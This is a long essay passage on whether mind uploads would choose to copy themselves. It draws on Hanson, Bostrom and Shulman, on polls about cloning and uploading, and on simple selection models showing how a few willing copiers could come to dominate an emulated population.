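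A rich upload might also set a high minimum standard of living for her copies. The economist Richard Easterlin argued in 1961 that people decide how many children to have by comparing their income with the standard of living they grew up with. The effect could be stronger for a copy, because it would remember its original's standard of living. Suppose the lawyer earns 200, has 160 left after paying 40 for hardware, and wants any copy to have at least half as much left. A copy would then need to earn at least 120 instead of 60, and if all other uploads set the same minimum, the wage would not fall below 120.

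Such a standard protects wages only if it doesn't fall along with them. At a wage of 120 the lawyer has 80 to live on, and if she still wants her copies to have half of what she has, she will accept 40 for them. Each fall in the wage would lower her standard again, until a copy could barely pay for its hardware. This would affect an upload that lived on investments less, because its standard of living would not depend on lawyers' wages.

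Other human priorities might do less to limit copying. According to *Two universal pathways in demographic transition*, researchers link fertility below the replacement rate to later childbearing, fewer marriages, and more interest in education and self-realisation. Children compete with these interests for a parent's time, but an upload could copy itself and resume its studies the same day. Norms could still discourage copying directly. Some uploads would dislike the idea of a duplicate, and friends or popular entertainment might spread the view that making one was vain or unkind to the copy.

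### No accidental copies

Births have never depended entirely on people wanting children. In an online discussion with Hanson, *Re: No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads* (2000), the programmer Hal Finney argued that for most people the evolved drive to reproduce is more a desire for sex than a longing to reproduce, and need not lead to rapid copying among uploads. An upload could presumably have as much sex as it liked in virtual reality without making a copy.

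Most economic models of fertility leave out contraception, but *Contraception and Development* (Strulik 2017) includes it. People in the model value sex for its own sake, and modern contraceptives work better than traditional methods but cost more. The economy gradually moves from a traditional state in which nobody uses modern contraceptives to a fast-growing one in which people do, and cheaper or more effective contraceptives make the change in fertility happen sooner. For uploads, sex and reproduction would be completely separate from the start. Unless a mind were stolen, which Hanson feared could lead to millions of illicit copies of it, a lasting copy would exist only because somebody had decided to make it.

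The best reason to expect restraint is that few uploads may want copies. The copying rate could then start near zero and stay there. Strictly speaking, such a population would never go through a demographic transition, because its rate of reproduction would never have been high.

Hanson replied that people also have strong evolved urges for children themselves, and gave his wife as an example. Finney asked why anyone would want copies that might face bonded servitude, subsistence wages and boredom. Hanson said he would enjoy knowing there were many copies of him, and would gladly create even very poor lives as long as they were worth living. Two uploads could therefore agree about what a copy's life would be like and still set very different minimum incomes.

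The urge for children is weak evidence of an urge for copies. An upload lawyer that longed for a baby would get little satisfaction from an adult copy of itself. Hanson suggested in 1994 that the wish for children might be the hardest human value to change in uploads. He expected that early uploads would have no way to create a baby's mind, and that even later, children would be a poor investment compared with adult copies. McAllister, Pepper and colleagues, in *The evolved psychological mechanisms of fertility motivation*, describe the mechanisms behind human decisions about children as poorly understood, which makes it hard to predict how those mechanisms would respond to copying.

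Some people want to leave something of themselves behind. Aarssen and Altman (2006), in *Explaining Below-Replacement Fertility and Increasing Childlessness in Wealthy Countries*, call this a "legacy drive". An upload that expected to live for centuries might feel less need for a successor. Another participant in the 2000 discussion, Emlyn, wanted to go on existing but did not necessarily want lots of copies. Hanson answered that such a person should get rich and wait rather than volunteer for an early upload with a 10 per cent chance of success. Once uploaded, they could protect themselves with backups, which need no income and do not compete for work.

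However, a copy can pay for itself at once, whereas a child in a rich country seldom repays the cost of raising it. In the example, the lawyer has 160 a month after paying for her hardware. If she made ten copies and each paid her 16 a month, she would have 320 and each copy would still have 144. She could set the terms before copying, and every copy would remember agreeing to them. Hanson suggested that such loans might be closer to a joint investment, and that lenders could discourage default by refusing to lend to any upload whose copies had deliberately failed to repay.

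An upload with no desire for copies might therefore make them for the money. This motive would be strongest while wages were high. If copies earned only 60, any payment to the lawyer would leave them with less than the 20 a month she thinks they need. The motive would also be stronger for an upload with few savings. If the lawyer already had 10,000 a month from investments, an extra 160 would raise her income by only 1.6 per cent.

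### What a wealthy upload might choose

Suppose the upload with 10,000 a month has fairly ordinary human attitudes. It does not need a copy's earnings, it has backups in case of accidents, and a copy would not satisfy a wish for a baby. It would probably want any copy to live well, partly because the copy would remember living well. If it wanted the copy to have half its own income to live on, the copy would need 5,040 a month including hardware. The copy could earn only 200 of that as a contract lawyer, so the original would have to give up nearly half its investments. Most uploads like this would probably make no lasting copies, or only one or two.

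An equally rich upload with different attitudes could make a great many copies. If it thought 20 a month was enough for a copy to live on, a tenth of its income would support 16 copies that never worked. Copies that earned at least 60 would cost it nothing, so it could make as many of those as there were jobs for. It might think it had a duty to make copies. *Futures with Digital Minds* lists ethical motives among the reasons someone might create large populations of happy digital beings.

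Human parents who want very large families are soon limited by time, health and their partner's willingness. A rich upload would face none of these limits, so if it made few copies, it would mainly be because it did not want more or would not accept a poor life for them.

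## People asked whether they would duplicate themselves

Uploads would start out with human attitudes, so people's answers offer some evidence about whether uploads would want copies of themselves. Pollsters have asked people since 1997 whether they would clone themselves, and psychologists have studied reactions to uploading and to imaginary duplicates. But hardly anyone has asked people whether they would want a second adult with all their memories living alongside them.

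### Cloning oneself

In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. In a poll of 1,005 American adults that month, 7 per cent said they would clone themselves if they had the opportunity (CNN/Time, *America*, 1997). Four years later, 5 per cent said they would and 93 per cent said they would not (Time/CNN, *America*, 2001). Each sample had about a thousand people, so the small drop could be chance.

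The British figure is almost the same. The polling company YouGov questioned 5,153 adults in May and June 2021 for Theos, a think tank that studies religion and society, and the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion. Theos' *Who wants to live forever* (2022) reports that 7 per cent would clone themselves if they could. *The promise of scientific immortality* (Waite and Spencer, 2022) reports that 11 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women said they would. People who were very confident in their knowledge of science were keener (14 per cent), but neither religion nor how much science people actually knew made a difference.

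Men in the same survey were also about twice as likely as women to want to live forever or to have their bodies frozen after death. Pregnancy might explain why women are less interested in cloning, since a man who wants a clone needs a woman to carry it, but neither of these other wishes involves a pregnancy. Men might therefore be more interested than women in copying their minds too.

A genetic clone is a poor stand-in for a copy of a mind. It would be a baby that someone would have to raise, in effect an identical twin born decades late, with none of the original's memories or skills. Most people seem to understand this, since 74 per cent of Americans in the 2001 poll thought that the clone of a dead person would not have that person's personality. Those who said they would clone themselves were therefore mostly saying that they would like an unusual kind of child. Someone could refuse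 that and still welcome an adult colleague who already knew their work, or might enjoy raising a twin but hate the idea of an adult with an equal claim to their house.

Some of the objections to cloning would not apply to copying minds either. CGS's *Detailed Survey Results*, a collection of polls on genetic technology, lists opponents' main reasons for objecting to human cloning in 2001. Religious belief came first, at 34 per cent. Another 22 per cent thought cloning interfered with individuality, and the same share feared uses such as clone armies. Fourteen per cent thought the technology was dangerous, which would be a much weaker reason if copying a mind were as routine as copying a file. But the worry about individuality would be stronger, because a copy would share far more with its original than a clone does. The share of people who would copy their minds could therefore be well above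 or below 7 per cent.

### Uploading oneself

Studies of uploading come closer in one way, because they concern a mind with its memories. In *The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues, 2021), 1,007 English speakers recruited online read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy their activity to a computer. His body then collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. Participants rated nine statements about what he had done, such as whether it was morally correct and whether he should be punished.

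People who scored higher on Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends, approved more, partly because they were also more willing to accept harming one person to save several. Psychopathy did not predict approval. In 2018, Laakasuo's group had found more approval among people who knew a lot of science fiction and among those who feared death. Religious people approved less in the United States, but not in Finland.

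*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) analyses the same 1,007 people's beliefs about death. On a scale from 1 to 7, average approval of uploading was 4.6 among those who believed in no afterlife, 4.2 among the uncertain and 3.9 among those who believed in one. People who felt that their lives mattered in the universe also approved a little less. Even the average among believers in an afterlife was close to the middle of the scale, so uploading does not seem to meet the near-unanimous rejection that cloning does.

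But people may approve of what a scientist does to himself without wanting to do it themselves. To avoid having two copies of the same person, the researchers in both papers used a story in which the body dies. Their results are therefore weak evidence about who would accept a duplicate, though they may be better evidence about who would upload. If the first uploads were volunteers, they would probably include a larger share of science-fiction readers, people afraid of death and perhaps manipulative people than the general public. Anyone who chose the scientist's procedure would also have already accepted that a copy of their brain was good enough.

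Thornton, Lang and colleagues came closest to asking people directly about copies in *Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (2024). They showed 128 people a website with clips from the television series *Upload* and the video game *Soma*, whose main character learns that he is a copy left behind by another version of himself. Most participants wanted to survive only as an original, but 28 per cent would also accept surviving as a copy. Thirty-eight per cent would upload their minds if their bodies were dying.

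These figures are much higher than those for cloning, but they come from a small group that had just spent over an hour on the subject. The clips could have pushed answers either way. The question was also about being a copy when the alternative might be death, and people who would accept that may not want a copy around while they are alive and well.

### Which of the two is me

Some people may be reluctant because they are unsure what copying would do to them. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of their body and brain. When the original was still alive and participants saw the copy only from the outside, 87 per cent said that the original was "you", 13 per cent said both were, and nobody chose the copy alone.

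Other participants read a description of waking up as the copy, feeling as if they had just switched bodies. A third of them identified with the copy alone, compared with 6 per cent of those who had not read it. This complicates the decision to copy oneself, because a person who agrees to it expects to be the original afterwards, and the copy will remember expecting the same thing.

The answers change again if the original disappears and two equally good copies replace it, a situation philosophers call fission. De Freitas and Rips told people about Derek, who steps into a teleporter and arrives at two houses at once. The table shows the share of participants who answered "both" in each case.

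| Case | Question | Answered "both" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy seen from outside, original alive | Who is you? | 13% |
| Participant imagines waking as the copy | Who is you? | 25% |
| Derek arrives at two houses | Who is Derek? | 62% |
| Both men then go home to Derek's wife | Who can get into bed with her? | 57% |

In an earlier experiment by Weaver and Turri, 70 per cent of participants gave the equivalent of "both". De Freitas and Rips doubt that people can really think of themselves as two people at once. When they asked participants to picture being in both houses, only 26 per cent reported two separate streams of experience. The rest pictured a single viewpoint, such as one that switched between the houses or showed them side by side like a split screen.

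Most early uploads would presumably face something between these cases. If an upload keeps running on its old machine while an operator starts a copy on a new one, there is still an obvious original. But the operator could instead start two copies on new machines and erase the original. That would be fission, even though the two minds might be exactly the same as in the first case.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit used fission, the division of one person into two, to argue that people worry too much about which one is "me". Suppose a woman divides this way, and each resulting person has all her memories and her whole character. She cannot be both, because they are different people who could be in different cities. She cannot be only one, because nothing favours one over the other. Strictly speaking, then, she is neither, and she has ceased to exist. Yet if only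 one of the two had come through, we would say that she had survived. It would be very strange if she died because the second came through as well.

Parfit concluded that psychological connection, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. A person who divides into two is connected in the right way to both of the resulting people, because their memories, intentions and character come from hers. She therefore has no reason to fear division as she would fear death.

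*Putting your money where your self is* (Woike, Collard and Hood, 2020) contrasts this with the view of another philosopher, Robert Nozick. Nozick thought that a person continues as whichever later person is closest to them, if anyone is close enough. If there is a tie, he thought, the original person no longer exists. He allowed people to differ about what counts as close. Woike and colleagues therefore asked 704 Americans to imagine an accident that would turn them into two people. Each would inherit some of their features, such as their body, memories or friends, and get the rest from a stranger. Participants had to divide $100,000 of compensation between the two in advance.

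Most often, people split the money equally between the two, perhaps partly because it seemed fair. Those who didn't gave more to whichever one would have their memories or personality. It made no clear difference which one kept their body, friends or possessions. A copied mind would have both the original's memories and personality, so many originals might well come to see a copy as close to them.

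Someone who accepts Parfit's argument has one less reason to refuse a copy, but still has hardly any reason to want one. If one future person with your memories is as good as survival, a second adds nothing to your survival. The argument may even discourage copying, because it implies you should care about a copy's suffering much as you care about your own.

### Other reasons to refuse

Philosophy would not settle whether the original or the copy gets the house. In 1560 the French authorities hanged Arnaud du Tilh, who had lived for three years as Martin Guerre, with Guerre's wife, children and property. He lost his case when the real Guerre came home from war. If du Tilh had been a copy of Guerre's mind, neither man would have been an impostor, because both would have remembered the wedding and loved the same woman.

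An upload could agree in advance on who keeps the job and the spouse, as in the offer to Hanson's lawyer, who would keep both. Her copy would remember agreeing but would still have lost them. The copy of a single person who rented a flat and disliked their job would lose much less. Fifty-seven per cent of participants thought both Dereks could get into bed with Derek's wife.

The original would also be responsible for starting a life that might go badly. Human parents accept a similar responsibility, but a copy might have more reason to complain, because it would know exactly what it had lost. The original could reply that the copy had made the same decision for the same reasons. This is a better answer than parents can give their children, but it would be little comfort to a copy that had since changed its mind.

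Thornton and colleagues asked participants to rank their three biggest worries about uploading from a list, with three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. Mental abuse or torture scored highest, with 95 points. Loss of meaning in life scored 71, hacking and being "just a copy or clone" scored 66 each, and ownership of one's mind scored 64.

These fears are reasonable. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, points out that whoever controlled a digital person's surroundings could have almost unlimited power over that person. If the law let server owners run anything on their machines, people could experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish a mind for anyone to download and abuse. Each copy on another machine would give thieves another target, and stealing any one of them would expose all the memories the copies shared. A cautious mind might keep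 one well-guarded backup and make no other copies.

### Survival, company and help

People are more open to duplication when it would keep someone alive. In the 2001 American poll, 21 per cent thought cloning someone was justified if it would save that person's life, about four times as many as would clone themselves. In Cryosphere Press's *The Cryonics Survey of 2022, part 2*, which surveyed people interested in freezing bodies for later revival, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about themselves 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. These respondents are hardly typical, and even they might be content with a backup that ran only if they died.

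A copy might also be good company. Thornton and colleagues found that being there for loved ones after death was by far the most attractive feature of uploading. A parent with a dangerous job, or one who had to spend years away, might make a copy for the same reason. Karnofsky imagines people making copies to study a philosophical question from several angles and then report back. Some people would surely enjoy arguing with a copy who understood them so well, though others would find it unbearable.

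Much of this help would require only temporary copies, which Hanson calls "spurs" in *The Age of Em*. Karnofsky thinks some digital people could be comfortable making spurs if the copies could look forward to a pleasant retirement, running at very low speed. A spur would be gone by the end of the day, so it would hardly compete with the original for their spouse or house.

Keeping one retired copy running at low speed would be cheap, but keeping many would not. If hardware costs 40 a month for a copy at ordinary speed, a copy running at a thousandth of that speed costs 0.04. A mind that made a hundred helpers a day and retired them all would have 36,500 retired copies after a year and would pay 1,460 a month to run them. It would probably have to end most of its helpers or merge them back into itself.

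It is unclear whether people would accept making spurs, temporary copies of themselves that end after a short time. On Parfit's view, a spur that ends after an afternoon loses little more than someone who forgets an afternoon, because almost everything about it continues in the original. The spur might not feel that way when it is about to end. No published poll seems to have asked people whether they would make a temporary copy, or whether they would be willing to wake up as one. The second question is harder, and someone who regularly makes spurs has to be able to answer yes to it.

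### Whether reluctance would last

Waite and Spencer ask whether resistance to cloning would fade as people got used to it, as happened with vaccination. Younger people in their survey were slightly more willing to clone themselves. This could mean that each generation is more open to cloning than the last, or that people lose interest as they get older.

Americans have slowly become more accepting of human cloning. Gallup polls found that 7 per cent considered it morally acceptable in 2002, 9 per cent in 2004 (Lyons, *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue*) and 13 per cent in 2013 (Gallup, *America*, 2013). Christianity Daily's *Americans becoming more conservative on sexual ethics* reports that cloning was the only one of Gallup's issues to gain acceptance in 2026. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* still lists cloning and extramarital affairs as the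 two least acceptable of 20 behaviours.

Human cloning has remained hypothetical, so we cannot tell from these figures how experience of it would affect opinion. Animal cloning is a better test because it has been real since the 1990s. In 2002, 29 per cent of Americans found it acceptable. The share rose to 34 per cent in 2013 but had fallen to 27 per cent by May 2026, the lowest Gallup has recorded. Test-tube babies also alarmed many people at first but are now widely accepted in the United States. The difference may be that most people know a family that fertility treatment has helped but see no obvious benefit from cloned animals. If so, copying would become acceptable only where people could see that it was useful.

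Attitudes can also harden as a technology gets closer. In a 1993 poll reported in Time's *Cloning*, 58 per cent of Americans thought cloning was morally wrong. In 1997, shortly after the announcement of Dolly the cloned sheep, 89 per cent called human cloning morally unacceptable. The questions may not have been identical, but such a large change suggests that people object less to things they do not expect to happen. Views of uploading, which are fairly mild in recent studies, could harden in the same way.

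If a mind made a copy and was glad of it, two minds would then remember deciding to copy and could see how it had turned out, which has no parallel in these polls. A mind that had always refused would have to rely on their accounts. Bad experiences would spread too, but a mind that regretted its first copy would be unlikely to make a second. Reluctance might therefore fade among minds that had tried copying while remaining strong among those that had not.

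In each of the three polls on whether people would clone themselves, conducted in two countries over 24 years, between 5 and 7 per cent said they would. Most people would probably be reluctant to copy their minds too, with a small minority willing, although that minority could be several times larger or smaller. The polls did not cover how many duplicates people would want, and someone who would like one may not want a hundred. If a million people with these attitudes became uploads, perhaps 50,000 to 70,000 would be open to making a copy. Far fewer might keep making copies for as long as each copy could cover its own costs, but the number is unlikely to be zero.

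## An upload economy: whether a few willing copiers would outnumber the rest

Hanson thinks that even a handful of uploads that kept making copies would transform the population. Their copies would be just as willing to copy themselves, so nearly every upload would soon be descended from those few, even if most of the original uploads had chosen not to copy themselves.

### Selection with faithful copies

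In his 1994 Extropy essay, Hanson began with humans. He argued that if children inherit their parents' values, evolution should eventually favour the values that lead to the largest population a given technology can sustain. He therefore saw Europe's falling populations as a temporary aberration that arose because conditions had changed faster than people could evolve. The *Introduction* to his 2016 book *The Age of Em* takes much the same view, describing low fertility in rich countries as the most dramatic sign that modern behaviour is maladaptive, or bad for survival and reproduction.

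Hanson cited a model by two economists, Hansson and Stuart (1990). In *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, they found that evolution would end with as many people as the environment could sustain, all with the preferences that best promote reproduction given the resources available. These people would value the well-being of each future generation as highly as their own and save accordingly. Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, points out that people in rich Western countries save far less than this, although risks that affect everyone at once might help explain the gap. Humans do not seem to have reached the end point, and the model does not predict when they would.

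Hanson expected selection to work much faster among uploads because copies would inherit their original's values almost exactly, and because the population could grow as fast as factories could build machines for it, if someone paid for the machines. Bostrom thought such a population might double in days or less.

Suppose there are a million uploads. A thousand of them copy themselves every month, as do all their copies. The other 999,000 never copy, and no mind ever ends.

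| Month | Restrained copiers | Willing copiers | Willing share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 999,000 | 32,000 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 999,000 | 1,024,000 | 50.6% |
| 15 | 999,000 | 32,768,000 | 97.0% |
| 20 | 999,000 | 1,048,576,000 | 99.9% |

As with the Amish, the number of willing copiers at the start makes little difference. A single willing copier would catch up with the other 999,999 after 20 months instead of ten. The polls could therefore overstate or understate the share of willing people tenfold without changing the outcome much, as long as the true share is not zero.

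Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016), asked why uploads would want more uploads, since copies, unlike children before birth control, are not a side effect of sex. This is a good reason to expect most uploads to be restrained about copying themselves, but the example already assumes that 99.9 per cent are.

Bostrom similarly noted that a man today who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate all the sperm he could to sperm banks, and hardly any man does. But he thought it safe to assume that at least some people now alive would upload if they could and then make many copies of themselves. Even perfect control over how later minds turned out would not prevent this, because these people would be there from the beginning.

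### How few it would take to lower wages

Wages could fall even before willing copiers became a majority. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra pay would get two productive ems to compete for the work. Two could be enough because each could supply any number of workers, so neither could keep the wage high if the other were ready to undercut it. Training shared among many copies would add little to the wage, so how far it stayed above the cost of hardware would depend mainly on the lowest pay the less willing of the two would accept for its copies.

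In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates how many people someone would have to scan to reach this point. He expects almost all wages to be within about four times the cost of hardware and its supporting services once 1,000 scanned humans are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful "tweaks", or small changes to an emulated mind, are available.

A pool of 1,000 could be enough because it would probably contain some unusual people. If one person in 200 were both good at a job and willing to keep copying for low pay, 1,000 people chosen at random would include at least two of them about 96 per cent of the time. If only one person in 10,000 qualified, the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. But the people scanned would not be a random sample. In his Slate Star Codex review of the book, Scott Alexander expects the volunteers for short-lived copying to be those who feel relaxed about copies being deleted,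 and he expects the economy to leave everyone else behind.

A wage of four times the cost of hardware is still well above subsistence. With hardware at 40 a month, the wage could be as high as 160. After paying for hardware, a copy would have 120 left, six times what the upload lawyer thought hers would need. The Bayesian Investor blogger, reviewing *The Age of Em*, asks whether wages would be 50 per cent above subsistence or 1 per cent, and reads Hanson as hinting at 50. The reviewer adds that one could just as plausibly call ems rich people with high living expenses. Willing copiers could therefore become nearly the whole population well before that population reached a Malthusian state.

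Lenders could speed up the shift to willing copiers. A copy needs a machine before it can earn anything, so someone usually has to pay for one first. At a wage of 60, a copy of the lawyer would have exactly the 20 a month she considers necessary, while a copy of the rival who can accept 5 would have 15 to spare. If the wage then dropped to 50, the lawyer's copy might decide that its life was no longer worth the effort and stop repaying its loan, but the rival's copy could carry on. Hanson therefore expected investors to look for the few capable people with "the most extreme and pliable values". If these investors also paid for the first scans, willing copiers could be a majority on the first day, without ten months of doubling.

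Hanson also considered that someone could drug or even torture copies to change their values, rerunning each experiment from an identical starting point until it worked. He did not advocate this, but thought someone would probably do it if it was effective. He suspected it would be unnecessary because people's values already vary so much.

### Copying that pays

Hanson expected uploads that were too shy about copying to fall behind. Those that "go wild in copying" because they like having lots of copies would be more numerous for a while, but they too would eventually fall behind, in both wealth and numbers.

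Suppose two families of copies each have savings of 24,000 and paid work for ten members. Each worker has 5 a month left after expenses. One family runs only those ten copies. The other adds 100 copies that have no work, at 40 a month each. The second family is now 11 times as large as the first, but it loses 3,950 a month and runs out of money after about six months. It then has to stop running the idle copies, which leaves it with ten members and no savings to buy machines when new jobs appear, while the first family can afford hundreds of months' worth of hardware.

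Selection would therefore favour willing copiers over reckless ones. Hanson expected it to favour whatever values gave a family the best long-term return on everything it bought, including copies, skills and leisure. Holidays that made workers more productive could persist, but merely pleasant ones would be "frills", and families that paid for many frills would gradually lose ground to those that did not.

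Such families would also need the right attitude to risk. *Evolved Preferences* (Hanson 1997) describes a paper by Lawrence Blume and David Easley on which investors evolution favours when reproduction is asexual, as copying is. The favoured investors are extremely patient, have accurate beliefs, and value wealth logarithmically, which means that each doubling of their wealth matters equally to them and losing half of it is as bad as doubling it is good.

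Suppose that every month a family can stake part of its wealth on a new line of work. Half the time the work succeeds and returns three times the stake; otherwise the stake is lost. On average, staking everything gives the highest return, 50 per cent a month. But the first failure would bankrupt the family, and the chance of getting through ten months without one is less than one in a thousand. A family that always staked half its wealth would double it in good months and halve it in bad ones, so its wealth would typically not grow in the long run. One that always staked a quarter would typically grow its wealth by about 6 per cent a month, the highest long-run rate for any fixed share.

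This caution applies to risks that a whole family takes together. If its copies take separate risks, the family can be much bolder. Suppose a copy costs 100 to set up and has a 10 per cent chance of earning 2,000. If it fails, it runs out of money and ends. Many people would refuse to make such a copy because it would probably die. A family that made 100 of them would spend 10,000 and earn 20,000 on average, and the chance that all 100 would fail is about one in 38,000. Hanson expected selection to favour minds that regarded the end of a recent copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

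A mind that wanted copies for their own sake would therefore be at a disadvantage if the desire was too strong. A mind that had no feelings about copies, but could judge well when one would earn money, might do better. Human longings for children may not carry over to copying, but this matters less because the families that selection favours would not need them.

### Copies that change their minds

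In the example of a million uploads, every copy stays willing forever. Suppose instead that after each monthly doubling, every willing mind, whether an original or a copy, has a probability *m* of becoming restrained for good. If there are *W* willing minds at the start of a month, they double to 2*W*, and a share *m* of these then stop copying. The willing population is therefore multiplied by

2(1 − *m*)

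each month. The restrained population gains 2*mW*. After long enough, the original 999,000 are a negligible part of the total and both groups grow at the same rate, with willing minds making up a share of 1 − 2*m*.

| Probability of becoming restrained | Willing share after 10 months | After 20 months | After 30 months | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.6% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | 100% |
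| 0.1 | 24.7% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 5.2% | 43.5% | 49.9% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% |

At *m* = 0.5, each willing mind and its new copy leave, on average, one willing mind between them, so the willing population stops growing. Above 0.5, it shrinks. A high-fertility human group likewise survives only if it retains enough members to replace itself. Because each mind becomes two, the willing population needs to retain at least 50 per cent.

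Below the threshold, the whole population eventually grows each month by a percentage equal to the share of minds willing to copy themselves. At *m* = 0.49, 98 per cent of minds would be restrained in the long run, but there would be no demographic transition because the population would still grow by 2 per cent a month and double about every three years.

An *m* of 0.25 a month seems implausibly high for humans, few of whom change their minds about family size that fast, but the typical em in Hanson's book runs about a thousand times faster. A month between copies would feel to it like 83 years, long enough to grow tired of copying, and it would have spent all that time among its own copies. Hanson noted that identical twins who grow up together differ more than those raised apart, and thought a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different, including in its values.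 He mentioned this as a source of variety for selection to act on, but it would also make some members of willing families restrained.

Selection would tend to reduce *m* itself. Suppose one willing mind in a thousand belongs to a steadfast family with an *m* of 0.01, while the rest have an *m* of 0.25. The steadfast family grows by a factor of 1.98 each month and the others by 1.5. After about 25 months, the steadfast family would make up half of all willing minds.

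Minds could also prevent such changes deliberately. Bostrom thought it would be easy to check that a new copy was identical to its original before running it. Preventing change afterwards would be much harder, because minds learn, grow older, meet new ideas and may add new abilities. He suggested "safety pacts", in which a mind lets others it trusts, perhaps including a copy of itself, undo changes it would not have approved. Such a pact could keep a willing mind's family copying or stop a restrained mind from ever starting.

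A restrained mind that becomes willing to copy itself can start a new family that doubles every month, while a change in the other direction removes only one mind from the willing population. If a million uploads all began restrained and one changed its mind, its family could outnumber the rest in less than two years. A society that relied on everyone's restraint would need that restraint to be almost perfectly permanent.

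### Groups of copies that act as one

Shulman described a more drastic way to keep values fixed. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related uploads whose members are ready to end their own lives for the group's aims. A superorganism could save a worker's mind at its sharpest, start a copy of it for each short task, and end the copy when the task was done, so nobody would work while tired or bored. Shulman thought this might make workers several times as productive at any task shorter than an hour.

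A superorganism might gain more from experiments. It could teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the ones that learned best as templates for the next round, and end the rest. Because it would keep going back to saved minds, its members would also never have time to develop new loyalties, so *m* in the example would be close to zero.

Members of a superorganism would have to accept being ended. Shulman pointed to a survey of philosophers in which more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought the person would die. People who thought they would die might still accept it for a cause, as some soldiers do. A superorganism could grow from a single suitable person, so it would not matter much if most people found the idea horrifying.

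Nearly all of a superorganism's members would be temporary copies, which the copying rate doesn't count. A superorganism might make no lasting copies and still fill a billion machines, so the number of minds running at any one time would be a better measure of its growth.

A superorganism could also choose to copy less. If someone sold an improved worker that was free to copy itself, its copies would soon drive down their own wages, and little of the profit would go to whoever paid for the improvement. A superorganism with shared values could limit its numbers without legal enforcement and keep the profit. The minds that selection favours would then be restraining their own copying. As with the families of lawyers, however, this restraint would probably last only while the group had no close competitor.

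Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that shared values are hard to maintain and unlikely to spread far. He argued that strong loyalty is common in small groups and rare in large ones, in nature and in human organisations. Copies that adapt to different jobs also learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. A group that keeps restarting from one saved mind would therefore innovate less, and its all-purpose template could be worse at every job than a specialist.

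Hanson also thought most of the benefits could come from ordinary property and contracts. An em could agree before copying that the copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer support itself. This would require people who accept such deals peacefully, but it would demand far less sacrifice than devotion to a superorganism. He conceded that groups might be somewhat larger than today's, since all the workers in one trade could be copies of a single highly trained em.

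Hanson's objection is persuasive for complicated work that takes months to learn, but less persuasive for tasks so short that a fresh copy loses nothing when it ends. Even where he is right, his specialists would still come from families that copy whenever copying is profitable. The two men disagree mostly about how closely the copies would cooperate.

### Numbers and wealth

Bostrom distinguished two ways one group can outcompete another. The losing group may run out of resources and die out, or it may survive at its original size while its share of the population and of total wealth keeps falling. In the example, all 999,000 restrained minds still exist after 20 months, and nothing in the calculation implies that they have become poorer.

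Hanson thought that an upload that resisted copying could live on its investments and become effectively immortal, although it would have to accept leaving "a rich but marginalized lineage". Anyone who lived on wages would be worse off. In Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines at first make human workers more valuable, but once machines mostly replace workers, wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

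Shares of wealth could change far more slowly than shares of the population. Suppose each of the million uploads begins with 10,000, invested at 1 per cent a month. The restrained minds then start with 99.9 per cent of the wealth. If they spend all their returns while the willing families reinvest all of theirs, the willing families would need about 58 years to become as rich as the restrained minds, compared with ten months to become as numerous.

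The restrained could keep most of their share of wealth forever if their spending stayed low. A mind with 10,000 that always spends 20 a month needs 2,000 to provide that income, and the other 8,000 can grow as fast as anyone else's money. Its wealth would never fall more than a fifth below that of a mind that started with the same amount and saved everything. Hanson expected minds that were too shy about copying to lose wealth as well as numbers, presumably because they would miss good investments in their own copies. But they could lend to other people's copies instead. He recommended that ordinary humans do something similar by owning shares in firms that lend to uploads. The restrained would lose much more if their spending rose with their wealth, as human spending usually does.

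Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, thinks wealth matters more than numbers. On Econlib (2016), he objected to Hanson's description of biological humans as "marginalized" in a world where they would be outnumbered but own nearly everything. He later added that nobody feels sorry for General Motors' main shareholders for not assembling cars. If uploads who limited their copying were the owners, then even as 0.1 per cent of the population they could presumably decide what the economy was for.

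Their property would have to be safe, though. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing human wealth, the chance of a seizure within one calendar year would be about 40 per cent, because fast ems could go through about a hundred generations in that time. Hanson answered that he had offered only a "reasonable hope" that humans would keep their wealth, based on ems relying on the same laws and banks. Bostrom also worried about less obvious theft, such as pressure on governments to pass laws that favour the faster-growing group. Restrained uploads would face the same risks as humans, and those risks would increase as the majority willing to copy themselves grew.

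### Machines and work for a billion copies

By month 20, the example contains more than a billion minds, and someone has to provide a machine for each and pay to run it. Hanson thinks an em economy could do this. According to his book, factories today can produce machines equivalent to their own in roughly one to three months. Since an em economy could make workers in factories too, he expects it to double about once a month, mainly through growth in the number of ems.

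Caplan called this Hanson's "single craziest claim". He argued that planning rules, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good locations would slow growth enormously, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world economy's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that someone could have said the same before farming or industry, but both eventually overcame the obstacles and brought huge jumps in growth.

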